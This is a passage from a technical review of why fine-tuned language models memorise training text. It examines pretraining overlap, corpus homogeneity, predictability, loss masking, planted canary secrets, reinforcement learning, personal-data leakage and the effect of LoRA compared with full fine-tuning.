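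Borkar and colleagues conclude that overlap with the pretraining data affects how the model learns a sequence, and that whether the model memorises it is affected by repetition in the fine-tuning corpus. They base the claim about repetition on a comparison of memorised sequences with equally learnable ones that the model did not memorise. The unmemorised sequences usually had far less overlap with the rest of the fine-tuning corpus.

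Both results are correlations, because the team did not vary the amount of overlap in either dataset. The experiments with planted copies provide separate evidence that repetition during fine-tuning causes memorisation. The evidence on pretraining is weaker. Stock phrases and number sequences are common in the Pile and would be easy for almost any model to predict, so a text's simplicity could explain both its high overlap and its low starting loss. The team also doesn't report whether memorised sequences overlap more with the Pile than similar unmemorised ones. The evidence linking pretraining to memorisation is therefore indirect, since overlap with the Pile is correlated with faster learning, which is correlated with memorisation in most of the corpora.

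A clearer test would be to pretrain two base models, adding a set of texts to the data of only one, and then fine-tune both on a corpus that contains those texts. If the model pretrained on the texts memorised more of them, prior exposure would be the cause.

Familiar text may also stay in the model longer. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined a version of OLMo 2 7B that its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. After further training on chemistry data, the model's loss on its earlier fine-tuning examples rose about four times as much for examples unfamiliar to the base model as for familiar ones. The examples compared had the same loss before the chemistry training. If the same applies to exact wording, early exposure to a familiar passage would have a more lasting effect than early exposure to an unfamiliar one. But the experiment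 measured loss, not whether the model could reproduce the examples.

### Familiarity and the gaps between corpora

Text on which the base model already had a low loss before fine-tuning accounts for little of the difference between corpora. After deduplication, Pythia memorised roughly 100 times as many sequences from The Stack as from FineWeb. Leaving out the sequences with a low starting loss raises this ratio to about 108. Such sequences made up at most 27% of what the model memorised in each of the 18 combinations of corpus and base model.

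Overlap with the pretraining data doesn't predict which corpora a model will memorise most, either. WildChat's conversations with ChatGPT could not have been in the Pile, which dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Apart from the few with a low starting loss, they also have very little overlap with it. Yet Pythia's memorisation rate was nearly 80 times higher on WildChat than on PG-19, a set of books that is part of the Pile. Pretraining on these books evidently did little to help the model reproduce them.

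Familiarity may matter more for the Enron emails, which are also in the Pile. Of the Enron sequences that Pythia memorised, 16% had a low starting loss, compared with 1% each for Qwen and Llama. This may help explain why Enron has the highest memorisation rate of the six corpora for Pythia but not for the other two models. Pythia's published rate could also include emails that the base model already reproduced.

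### Which corpus a copied passage came from

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text that isn't in the fine-tuning corpus. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that commercial models fine-tuned on some books reproduced passages from others, which they attribute to memorisation during pretraining. They estimate that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

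In September 2026, Cooper disputed the estimate in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text from earlier training and accepts the longest passages as genuine reproduction, but objects that the estimate counts matches of as few as five words, which a capable model could produce by chance or from information in the prompt. Cooper also objects that the researchers did not run the same test on books that the models could not have trained on.

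A revised version of the paper reports that, where the fine-tuning books and the test books had different authors, an average of 77% of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. The share in long matches varies widely between books, and for one children's novel these matches alone covered 69% of the text. Liu and colleagues also added comparisons with unrelated books, which showed a level of chance matches well below their results. These comparisons address coincidence more directly than information in the prompt. A test on books published after the models' training would address both.

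The remedy for a memorised passage depends on which corpus it came from. When a fine-tuned model reproduces a customer's address, deleting the address from the fine-tuning corpus and retraining should help if the model learned it there, but will not help if the base model had already memorised it. Misidentifying the source can also distort a comparison between two fine-tuned models, because a corpus full of public licence notices that the base model had already memorised will appear to cause more memorisation than it does.

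Testing the starting model with the same prompts catches many cases where it already knew the text, but a model can have memorised a passage without reproducing it in the test. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced large parts of several books, while Meta's instruction-tuned version reproduced far less. Further fine-tuning restored much of the copying. Someone who had tested only the instruction-tuned version as the starting model could wrongly conclude that it learned the passages during the further fine-tuning.

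Searching the fine-tuning corpus for the passage can also mislead if the search misses near-duplicates. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports that retrained models still completed about 40% of the removed sequences when the filters caught only exact matches, but only about 1% when the filters also caught near-duplicates.

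## Corpus homogeneity

Corpus homogeneity is how much the documents in a fine-tuning corpus resemble one another, whether or not they resemble the pretraining data. In their second hypothesis, Lee and colleagues use this property to explain why their COVID-19 model copied so much more than their other two models.

### Measuring homogeneity

Lee and colleagues represent each document by a tf-idf vector, a list with one number for every word in the corpus. A common formula for that number is

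$$\text{weight} = \text{count of the word in the document} \times \ln\frac{\text{documents in the corpus}}{\text{documents that contain the word}}$$

A word has a high weight if it is frequent in the document but rare in the corpus, and a weight of zero if every document contains it. The similarity of two documents is the cosine of the angle between their vectors *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

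The cosine between two documents is 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. The homogeneity of a corpus is the mean cosine over all pairs of documents.

For example, a corpus might consist of three documents: "masks reduce infection", "vaccines reduce infection" and "masks protect nurses". The words "masks", "reduce" and "infection" each occur in two documents, so their weight is ln(3/2), or 0.405. The other words each occur in one document, so their weight is ln 3, or 1.099.

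| Document | masks | reduce | infection | vaccines | protect | nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 1.099 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

The cosine is 0.378 for documents 1 and 2, 0.146 for documents 1 and 3, and 0 for documents 2 and 3. The homogeneity of the corpus is the mean of these, about 0.175.

A corpus of 200,000 documents has about 20 billion pairs, but nobody has to compare them one by one. If *S* is the sum of all *n* vectors after scaling each to length 1, then

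$$\text{homogeneity}=\frac{|S|^2-n}{n(n-1)}$$

This works because the squared length of *S* contains the cosine of every pair twice, plus 1 for each document paired with itself.

The measure ignores word order, so two documents can have a cosine of 1 without sharing a long passage. Two papers on different subjects can contain the same copyright notice and still have a low cosine. Stock phrases count for little if most documents contain them, which may be why patent claims can follow set formulas without forming a very homogeneous corpus.

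Document length also affects the homogeneity score. Two single sentences about a disease may have no words in common, but two long papers about it will share many. The COVID-19 excerpts had five paragraphs each, so they may score higher than the arXiv abstracts partly because they are longer.

### Alike documents and copied documents

Homogeneity and duplication are different properties, but both raise the mean similarity. For example, a corpus of 10,000 different articles about one disease might have a similarity of 0.04 between every pair. Another corpus of 10,000 documents could have the same mean similarity if it contained four documents that occur 1,000 times each and 6,000 documents on unrelated subjects. Copies of the same document would have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs a similarity of 0, and about 2 million of the 50 million pairs would be copies.

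In one pass over the mixed corpus, a model trains on each of the four repeated documents 1,000 times. In one pass over the disease corpus, it trains on every article once but meets the same terms and facts thousands of times. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | If copies cause memorisation | If general likeness causes memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the model reproduces | Passages that occur many times | Passages from anywhere in the corpus |
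| Effect of removing near-duplicates | Memorisation almost disappears | Memorisation hardly changes |
| Unique documents on one topic | Little memorisation | More memorisation than with unique documents on many topics |

General similarity between documents is only a weak reason to expect verbatim memorisation. Articles about one disease share terms and facts but not exact wording. In tests by Shilov and colleagues, even paraphrases that repeated the whole content of a passage added much less to memorisation than exact copies did. Still, the small effects could add up in a corpus with hundreds of paraphrases of one passage.

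The results of the six-corpus study are better explained by duplication than by homogeneity. Borkar and colleagues found that almost all unmemorised sequences were unique, while memorised ones often had near-duplicates. They did not measure how homogeneous their corpora were, but a common topic is unlikely to explain WildChat's high memorisation rate, since its users asked ChatGPT about many different subjects.

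### The experiment with similar documents

By the tf-idf measure, the COVID-19 corpus was more than twice as homogeneous as the patent and arXiv corpora. To test whether this affected memorisation, Lee and colleagues trained two new COVID-19 models, one on the 188,880 documents left after removing 11,120 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the other on 188,880 documents drawn at random. Both models trained for about 42,390 steps and then generated 5,000 documents with each decoding method. The table shows how many contained text copied from the fine-tuning corpus, in the order verbatim / paraphrase / idea.

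| Decoding method | Random selection | Similar documents removed | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 15 / 64 / 22 | 10 / 49 / 25 | 101 to 84 |
| Top-*k* | 11 / 301 / 238 | 11 / 203 / 184 | 550 to 398 |
| Top-*p* | 21 / 190 / 111 | 11 / 153 / 94 | 322 to 258 |

The totals fell by 28% under top-*k* sampling and 20% under top-*p* sampling, both statistically significant reductions. The 17% reduction under plain sampling was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

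The original COVID-19 model, also trained without the filter, provides a rough check on whether differences between training runs could explain the reductions. It copied in 10.8% of its documents under top-*k* sampling and 6.9% under top-*p*, compared with 11.0% and 6.4% for the new unfiltered model and 8.0% and 5.2% for the filtered model. The two unfiltered models' rates are closer to each other than to the filtered model's, so the filter probably did reduce copying.

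The filter's effect on verbatim copying is much less clear. Under top-*k* sampling, there were 11 verbatim cases both with and without the filter. Over all three decoding methods, the total fell from 47 to 32, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### From the results to the conclusion

Lee and colleagues conclude that homogeneity increases copying. They base this on the premises that the COVID-19 corpus was the most homogeneous, that the model trained on it copied the most, and that removing similar documents made a model copy less. These premises are reasonably well supported, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

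The match between homogeneity and copying is based on only three corpora. If the two were unrelated, the most homogeneous of three corpora would still be the most copied one time in three. The COVID-19 corpus also differed from the others in ways that could affect copying, such as its longer documents and its hundreds of publishers' notices. Homogeneity would also need to have a very steep effect to explain the difference, since a corpus a little over twice as homogeneous led to at least fifty times as much verbatim copying.

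Removing similar documents is a more direct test, but the filter mainly removed near-copies. Two documents that each contain 100 different words of equal weight must share 80 of them to reach a cosine of 0.8. Two versions of one paper easily overlap that much, but independently written papers rarely do, even if they are about the same disease. The filter therefore tests the effect of near-duplicates, which other experiments had already shown to increase memorisation.

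The filter also left the homogeneity of the corpus almost unchanged. The 11,120 documents were 5.6% of the corpus, so pairs within this group made up 0.3% of all pairs. Even if all 11,120 had been identical, these pairs would have contributed only about 0.003 to the mean similarity. A document with one near-copy but typical similarity to the rest hardly affects the mean. To test the effect of homogeneity, a researcher would have to change how similar the typical pair of documents is.

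The filter reduced the number of flagged documents across the three decoding methods by about a quarter, from 973 to 740. Some of the remaining 740 may not be copying at all, and others could come from repeated passages that a whole-document filter cannot find. Two papers with the same BMJ copyright statement, one on vaccines and one on hospital staffing, would have a cosine similarity far below 0.8, so both would stay in the corpus. That would explain why verbatim copying hardly changed under top-*k* sampling.

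### Matches that arise by chance

Paraphrases and copied ideas made up 95% of the flagged documents from the unfiltered model. In one case, the COVID-19 model wrote that natural killer cells are important because they provide the first line of defence against pathogens. The detector matched this to a corpus sentence about their role in the first line of defence against viruses. The model also listed heart disease, diabetes and hypertension as risk factors for severe COVID-19, as did one of the papers. Both statements are common knowledge in medicine, so a model could produce them without having memorised either paper.

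The detector's high precision does not rule this out. Lee and colleagues checked its results by hand, but they judged what kind of match there was between two passages, which doesn't establish whether the model took its passage from the paper.

Chance matches are more likely in a homogeneous corpus because more documents could match. If a generated document has a probability *q* of matching any one paper on its subject by chance, and the corpus contains *M* such papers, the probability of at least one match is

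$$1-(1-q)^M$$

if the matches are independent. Suppose *q* is one in a million. In a corpus of 200,000 papers about one disease, 18% of generated documents would have a chance match. In a corpus that covers many fields and has only 2,000 papers on each subject, the figure would be 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a difference in homogeneity could make the detector flag about 90 times as many documents for one model as for another, even if neither had memorised anything.

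Chance matches could also account for some of the filter's effect. Papers with close neighbours probably come from the most crowded topics. A model trained without those papers may write about these topics less often, so the detector would find fewer matches by chance.

The missing control is a comparison with held-out documents from the same corpus. Lee and colleagues held out a fifth of each corpus, about 40,000 COVID-19 papers, so they could have run it without training another model:

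1. Remove any held-out paper that has a near-copy in the training set, because the model has in effect trained on it.
2. Draw equal numbers of papers from the training set and from the remaining held-out papers.
3. Run the detector on the same generated documents against each group.
4. Subtract the number of matches with held-out papers from the number of matches with training papers.

If 300 generated documents matched the training papers and 240 matched the held-out ones, for example, only about 60 would be evidence of copying.

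This control matters less for the verbatim cases, because two authors are very unlikely to write the same 256 characters independently, so those cases remain good evidence that the COVID-19 model memorised more than the other two. But the ratio of about 540 between the COVID-19 and patent models comes mostly from paraphrases and copied ideas, and nobody knows how many of those are chance matches.

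### Entropy and memorisation

Homogeneity could also work indirectly. Documents that resemble one another are easier to predict, and some researchers have proposed that models memorise predictable text more readily. One measure of predictability is entropy. If *p* is the share of a text's tokens that are a particular token, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum p\log_2 p$$

with one term for each different token. An ending of 50 tokens that are all different has an entropy of 5.6 bits, and one that alternates between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit.

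Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, tested the link between entropy and memorisation on pretrained models with public training data. They gave each model the first 100 tokens of a training sequence, had it generate the next 50, and counted the single-token edits needed to turn the output into the true ending. Across 240,000 sequences, the correlation between an ending's entropy and the number of edits was about 0.6. Models tended to reproduce low-entropy endings more accurately, but there were many exceptions.

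The correlation became much stronger when the team grouped all endings with the same number of edits, calculated the entropy of each group's tokens, and compared the 51 groups. It was 0.945 for OLMo-2 7B and between 0.92 and 0.97 for three other models, but only 0.81 for OpenLlama 7B.

These figures are of little use for predicting which texts a model will memorise, because pooling averages out the differences between individual sequences that a prediction has to capture. The groups also depend on the model's output, so nobody can form them before training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot predict memorisation for a single sequence.

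Group size is also a problem, because smaller groups can contain fewer different tokens, which limits their entropy. Models reproduce few endings almost perfectly, so the groups with the fewest edits are small. The endings that OLMo-2 reproduced perfectly contained only about a thousand different tokens. When the team divided each group's entropy by the maximum possible for its number of different tokens, the relationship reversed, with a correlation of −0.91.

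The same pattern appeared in text outside OLMo-2's training data. On questions from LiveBench, a benchmark published after that data, the correlation was 0.965. In one case, the model almost perfectly continued a table of zeros. The relation therefore partly reflects how easy a text is to predict. Among 16 topic groups, the correlation was weakest for genetics and biomedical research, at 0.75, so the relation is a poor basis for explaining memorisation of a corpus of COVID-19 papers.

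Guessing affects exact-match tests too. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) examined sequences from the Pile for which Pythia models reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly. They classed a sequence as a guess if it followed a counting or repeating pattern, or if its ending largely overlapped with its opening, and as recall otherwise. A significant share of the sequences were guesses, such as a series of drawing commands in which the numbers rise by one on each line. To see whether the distinction reflects a difference inside the model, they trained small neural networks to identify the classes from the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The networks separated guesses, recalled sequences and unmemorised ones well.

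A fixed standard for memorisation can give very different results for predictable and unpredictable corpora. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) applied one recollection threshold to two languages with different entropies. By this standard, the model memorised almost all of the low-entropy training strings and none of the high-entropy ones.

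### Compressibility in the six-corpus study

Borkar and colleagues tested predictability on fine-tuned models, after removing duplicates and text the base model could already complete. They measured predictability by how far zlib, a standard compression program, could shrink each sequence, since repetitive text shrinks the most.

Memorised sequences were more compressible on average, but compressibility predicted memorisation only weakly. Across the 18 combinations of corpus and base model, a classifier that used only compressibility had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers based on the base model's loss had AUCs between 0.80 and almost 1. Compressibility was least useful for web pages, with an AUC of 0.46 for Qwen, 0.57 for Llama and 0.62 for Pythia.

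Predictability to the base model identifies memorised sequences better than compressibility does, but not for every corpus. Borkar and colleagues also ranked a second sample from each corpus by the base model's perplexity alone and looked at the most predictable 1% of sequences. For Pythia, these contained 89% of the memorised web pages and 96% of the memorised book passages, but only 7% of the memorised conversations. Part of the difference arises because Pythia memorised about 3.9% of the conversations, so 1% of the sample could contain at most about 26% of the memorised ones, but 7% is still far below that limit. The corpora where perplexity works best also have the lowest memorisation rates, so predictability helps to identify which web pages a model memorises but doesn't explain why it memorises so many more conversations.

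### Predictable text can be harder to memorise

*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) found that models memorised random strings more slowly when the strings were more predictable. The models were trained on strings of random letters from alphabets of 2 to 26 letters. Strings from smaller alphabets have lower entropy, and the models at first predicted them more accurately because there were fewer letters to choose from. They then memorised these strings more slowly than the high-entropy ones. The same happened with strings that all used 26 letters but in which one letter was much more common, so the cause was the entropy and not the size of the alphabet.

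A likely reason is that a model has fewer clues to its position in low-entropy text. In a random string of 1,000 letters from a two-letter alphabet, a given run of five letters occurs about 31 times, and the letter after it varies. With 26 letters, a run of five almost never occurs twice, so it identifies the next letter. Álvarez Lucendo's master's thesis, *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, proposes more generally that the speed of memorisation depends on how hard it is to identify a sequence from its context, not on how much information the sequence contains.

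If this applies to ordinary text, a homogeneous corpus could be easy to predict but hard to memorise. A model would learn the wording of a form letter quickly, but a prompt taken from one letter may fit thousands of others with different names and amounts. The patent claims in the GPT-2 study may be an example, since they were easy to predict but rarely copied.

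## What the model is trained to predict and which weights are trained

Two models can memorise different amounts of the same text because their developers trained them to predict different parts of it or trained different weights. Many fine-tuned models that share a base differ in these ways. For example, one developer may train the base to summarise customer emails and another may train it to sort them. These differences cannot explain the gaps that Lee and colleagues and Borkar and colleagues found between corpora, because each team trained all its models in the same way.

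### Which tokens the loss covers

Lee and colleagues and Borkar and colleagues trained their models to predict every token of the corpus, as in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning usually works with pairs instead. Each pair has an input *x*, such as a patient's question, and a target *y*, such as a doctor's reply. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ell_i,\qquad \ell_i=-\ln P(y_i \text{ given } x \text{ and the target tokens before } y_i)$$

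The sum runs over the *T* tokens of the target, where *yᵢ* is the *i*-th token. The model uses the input to predict the target, but the loss has no term for predicting the input. Developers call this masking the input. Some developers leave the input unmasked, which adds a term to the loss for each input token.

Suppose the input is "The code for Dr Okafor is 2893. Is this message urgent?" and the target is "No". With masking, the loss depends only on the probability of "No". Without it, the loss also includes a term for the code, so each training step makes "2893" more likely after "The code for Dr Okafor is". Masked training still changes the weights that process the code, since the answer is computed from the whole input, but it doesn't directly train the model to produce the code.

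Masking also means that two models can have the same number of steps, passes and exposures but train on very different numbers of predictions. For example, two models might each train on 10,000 inputs of 300 tokens, with the loss masked on the inputs. If one writes 60-token summaries and the other writes one-token labels, the first processes 3.6 million tokens and the second about 3 million. But the first trains on 600,000 predictions and the second on only 10,000.

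### Differences between tasks

*Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of tasks, but it uses small models that are now old. The team fine-tuned T5-base, a Google model with 220 million weights, on five tasks. One part of T5 reads the input and another writes the output, and the loss covers only the output. The team still looked for memorised inputs, because these usually contain more information than the outputs.

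The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of 10,000 training inputs, or 15 tokens where the inputs were short. They used the same kind of plagiarism detector as Lee and colleagues to compare the output with the remaining text of all the inputs. A match needed only 50 characters, compared with 256 for verbatim copying in the GPT-2 study.

| Task | Inputs | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Increase in points |
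|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | News articles | 13.98% | 22.33% | 8.35 |
| Medical dialogue | Patients' questions | 1.60% | 8.27% | 6.67 |
| Reading comprehension | Wikipedia passages | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.07 |
| Sentiment classification | Film reviews | 0.78% | 0.80% | 0.02 |
| Translation | English sentences | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The increase in each task's rate is a better measure of the effect of fine-tuning than the final rate, because the base model's rates on the summarisation and reading comprehension corpora already differed by a factor of about 175. After fine-tuning, the rate for summarisation was about 150 times the rate for reading comprehension. Almost all of the increase was in paraphrases. Verbatim copying rose by 0.65 percentage points for summarisation and not at all for dialogue, so the table is weak evidence of how tasks would compare under the standard verbatim test.

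The number of passes over the fine-tuning data also differed, because the team trained each model until it performed about as well as a public model on the same task. That difference doesn't explain the gap. The sentiment model's rate stayed between 0.78% and 0.80% whether it made one pass or ten, while the dialogue model's rate was 1.60% after one pass, the same as the base model's, and 8.27% after ten. In a repeat with GPT-Neo 125M, the increases were 19.1 points for summarisation, 5.3 for dialogue and 0.3 or less for the other tasks.

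Each task had its own corpus, so news articles might be easier to memorise than film reviews. To test this, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base on the same customer reviews from a clothing-rental company for two tasks, briefly summarising each review and classifying it as positive or negative. The summarisation model memorised more. Duplicates, overlap with the pretraining data and homogeneity can't explain this difference, because the inputs were identical.

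The test doesn't show which feature of the task affects memorisation. A summary has more tokens than a label, so the summarisation model also trained on more predictions. The form of the output could also affect the measured rate. A model that has learned to answer in one word may do so when prompted with part of a review, and one word is too short for a 50-character match even if the weights retain the whole text. This probably didn't happen often with the film reviews, since a model that wrote only labels would have had a rate of zero, not 0.80%. A measure based on probabilities, such as the canary exposure score, would avoid the problem of one-word answers.

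### How much of the input a task needs

Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model memorises more when its task requires more of the information in the input. They illustrate this with a simplified mathematical model. A text is a matrix *Z*, with *d* numbers for each of its *D* tokens, and it is built from a smaller *k* × *K* matrix *X* of hidden features:

$$Z=UXV$$

The columns of *U* and the rows of *V* are perpendicular and have length 1. A sentiment classifier needs only one number, *a*ᵀ*Xb*, where *a* and *b* pick out the relevant features. A summariser needs all of *X*. The best solutions are

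$$f_{\text{sentiment}}(Z)=(Ua)^{\top}Z\,(V^{\top}b),\qquad f_{\text{summary}}(Z)=U^{\top}ZV^{\top}$$

The classifier has to learn *d* + *D* numbers, and the summariser has to learn *dk* + *DK*. With *d* = 768, *D* = 512 and *k* = *K* = 50, for example, the classifier learns 1,280 numbers and the summariser learns 64,000. Zeng and colleagues argue that a model that learns more from its data tends to memorise more of it, and that the summariser's output contains enough information to reconstruct the input.

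The argument has a gap because a model could learn *U* and *V* perfectly without storing any article. They are the same for every text and describe how to extract features from it. Reconstructing an article also requires the model's output for the whole article, but the memorisation test supplies only its opening. The mathematical model is also linear, unlike a real language model, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that extending it is an unsolved problem.

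Their other evidence is the attention weights between output and input tokens. Attention was spread over much of the input in summarisation and dialogue, but concentrated on a few tokens in sentiment classification and reading comprehension. The base model had similar patterns before fine-tuning, so the team proposes using these patterns to predict which tasks will cause memorisation.

This correlation across five tasks doesn't establish that broad attention causes memorisation. Translation also fits that explanation less easily, because a translator has to convey almost everything in the source sentence, yet this model had a memorisation rate of zero. Zeng and colleagues argue that each translated word depends on only a few source tokens. Another possibility is that many sentences had too little text left after the 15-token prompt to produce a match.

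### Secrets the model can copy

The canary experiments described earlier all left the secret code out of the input, but Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained models on inputs that contained it. On Banking77, each canary was a bank customer's query with an invented name and a four-digit reference code. The target contained the query's category, the name and the code. The loss covered only the target, so the model was trained to produce the code whether or not the input contained it.

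After training, the team removed the code from the input and calculated the canary exposure score. They did the same with a model that reads screenshots, using longer codes of letters and numbers.

| Model and task | Median score, code visible in training | Median score, code hidden in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Banking77 | Below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.29 by 16 appearances |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 by 4 appearances |

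The scores in the last column are the highest possible, and those in the middle column are close to chance. The Banking77 result for visible codes comes from a single run, but the team found the same contrast when they fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3 to rewrite emails.

The models trained on visible codes reproduced every code when it was in the input. To test whether they were copying the code or reproducing it from training, the team replaced it with a different one. The Banking77 model then gave the new code every time and the screenshot model gave it 91.2% of the time, so both had learned to copy the code in the input.

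Copying removes the need to store the code because it leaves almost no error for training to correct. If *z* is the model's raw score for the correct token and *p* is the probability it gives that token, the loss changes with the score as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=p-1$$

When the code is hidden, the model at first gives the correct digit a probability of about 0.1, so the gradient has a size of about 0.9. The model can then reduce its loss only by connecting the digits with the customer's name or other details of the query. When the code is visible and the model copies it with a probability of 0.999, the gradient has a size of 0.001, 900 times smaller. Repeating the canary 64 times in this case adds up 64 tiny updates, which mostly reinforce copying.

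The model also memorises more when the code is harder to work out from the input. In some experiments, the input contained the code in another form, such as 00101101001101, which is 2893 in binary. Scores were generally between those for visible and hidden codes. In a screenshot experiment with four appearances of each canary, shifting every character four places along the alphabet or the digits raised the median score to 3.05. Reversing their order as well raised it to 8.76, although the input fully determined the code in both cases.

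Two corpora that repeat each secret equally often could therefore lead to very different amounts of memorisation. Suppose one company trains a model to rewrite draft letters that already contain a customer's account number, and another trains a model to write the same letters from notes that leave the number out. The number appears equally often in both sets of targets, but only the second model has to learn which number belongs to which customer.

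This seems to conflict with the high rate for summarisation in Zeng and colleagues' study. Most facts in a summary are also in the article, so the model should be able to copy them without storing them. The two studies may measure different things. A canary tests whether the model has connected one unpredictable code with one record, whereas the plagiarism detector accepts a loose match with any of the inputs. A model that learns to write like a news agency could produce more of those matches. The model may also store some of a summary's wording and emphasis, which can't be fully worked out from the article.

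### Learning from rewards instead of targets

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, so there is no target text to predict. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, using the same set of trained weights for both. At equal accuracy on three-digit addition, the supervised model stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as the GRPO model did.

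The difference was larger for planted secrets. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. GRPO can reinforce a secret only if the model happens to write it, and the model rarely or never did. A random guess at an eight-digit number has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right.

### Personal data that occurs only in inputs

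Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) report in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that personal data occurring only in the input can leak even when training rewards only the target. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks whose targets contained no personal data: classifying synthetic financial documents, extracting findings from German pathology reports, and writing follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries. To test for leakage, they prompted the model with the 50 tokens before a name or other personal detail.

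On the financial documents, the share of personal details that the model produced rose from 10.0% before fine-tuning to 11.3% afterwards. The high starting rate suggests that many details were easy to guess, and the documents contain repeated placeholders such as "John Doe". The number of distinct details extracted rose by less than 3%, from 5,162 to 5,302, and the number of distinct names fell from 1,758 to 1,720.

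The hospital data gives weaker evidence of leakage. With greedy decoding, the model produced no names from the pathology reports before or after fine-tuning. On the discharge summaries, it produced one name before fine-tuning and an average of 0.8 afterwards. When the first letter of the name was added to the prompt, the base model produced 25 names, and five versions fine-tuned with different random seeds produced 91, 36, 36, 36 and 29. The average of 45.6 is well above 25 mainly because of one run. The number of different names was 15 before fine-tuning and averaged 14 afterwards.

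Fine-tuning made the model more confident in the true names from the discharge summaries. That could mean it had memorised them, or that it had learned how hospital letters introduce a name. Comparing its confidence in these names with its confidence in names from letters outside the training set would help to distinguish these explanations.

Szep and colleagues do not state whether they masked the inputs, so it is also unclear whether these results conflict with the canary study. If they didn't mask them, the loss covered the personal data directly, even though the data was irrelevant to the task. If they did, the leakage must have come from weight changes that helped the model produce the target. Findings from other studies differ on how much masking helps. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that masking made training queries impossible to extract, while *The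 Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that it reduced extraction but did not eliminate it. Both studies used base models that an attacker had tampered with, so their extraction rates don't apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

How often a name occurred in the discharge summaries explained only about 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the team raised the learning rate about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. Masked inputs would also explain the weak relationship, because extra copies of a masked name don't directly train the model to produce it.

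The ranking of tasks also differs from Zeng and colleagues'. The classification model leaked the most personal data, and the model that wrote follow-up plans leaked less. The corpora were too different for this to refute the earlier finding, but it is a reason not to predict leakage from the type of task alone.

### Which weights change

In full fine-tuning, training can change every weight in the model. Cheaper methods change only a few weights or add new ones. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter:

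$$W_{\text{new}}=W+s\,BA$$

Here *s* is a fixed scale. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096, *B* could be 4,096 × 16 and *A* 16 × 4,096. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in *B*. At rank 16, training changes 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8% as many.

Prompt-based methods do not change any of the original weights. Prompt tuning learns a short series of vectors that are placed before the input as if they were extra tokens. P-tuning generates these vectors with a small additional network. Prefix tuning adds learned vectors to every attention layer.

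In *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on Wikipedia text. They trained with each method for five passes using the same settings, then used the loss to tell training passages from unseen ones. The table shows the membership AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Base model | Full fine-tuning | Output layer only | LoRA | Prompt-based methods |
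|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.49–0.50 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 1B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.48–0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48–0.49 |

With the same base model and text, changing only the fine-tuning method could move detection from chance to almost perfect. But the methods may not learn equally well at the same learning rate. Small adapters and learned prompts often need higher rates, and a model that had barely changed from its base would also have an AUC near 0.5. When Llama 2 7B learned to turn structured facts into sentences, the prompt-based methods did score above chance, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.63, compared with 0.85 for LoRA.

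Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found a similar difference in the text that models generate. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models for ten passes on scientific papers published after GPT-2's release, generated text from them without a prompt, and ran the plagiarism detector on the output. When each paper occurred 20 times in the corpus, giving 200 exposures over the ten passes, more than half of the outputs from the fully fine-tuned small GPT-2 contained paraphrased training text. With the same number of exposures, copying stayed close to zero when they used LoRA or trained only the output layer and the two layers before it.

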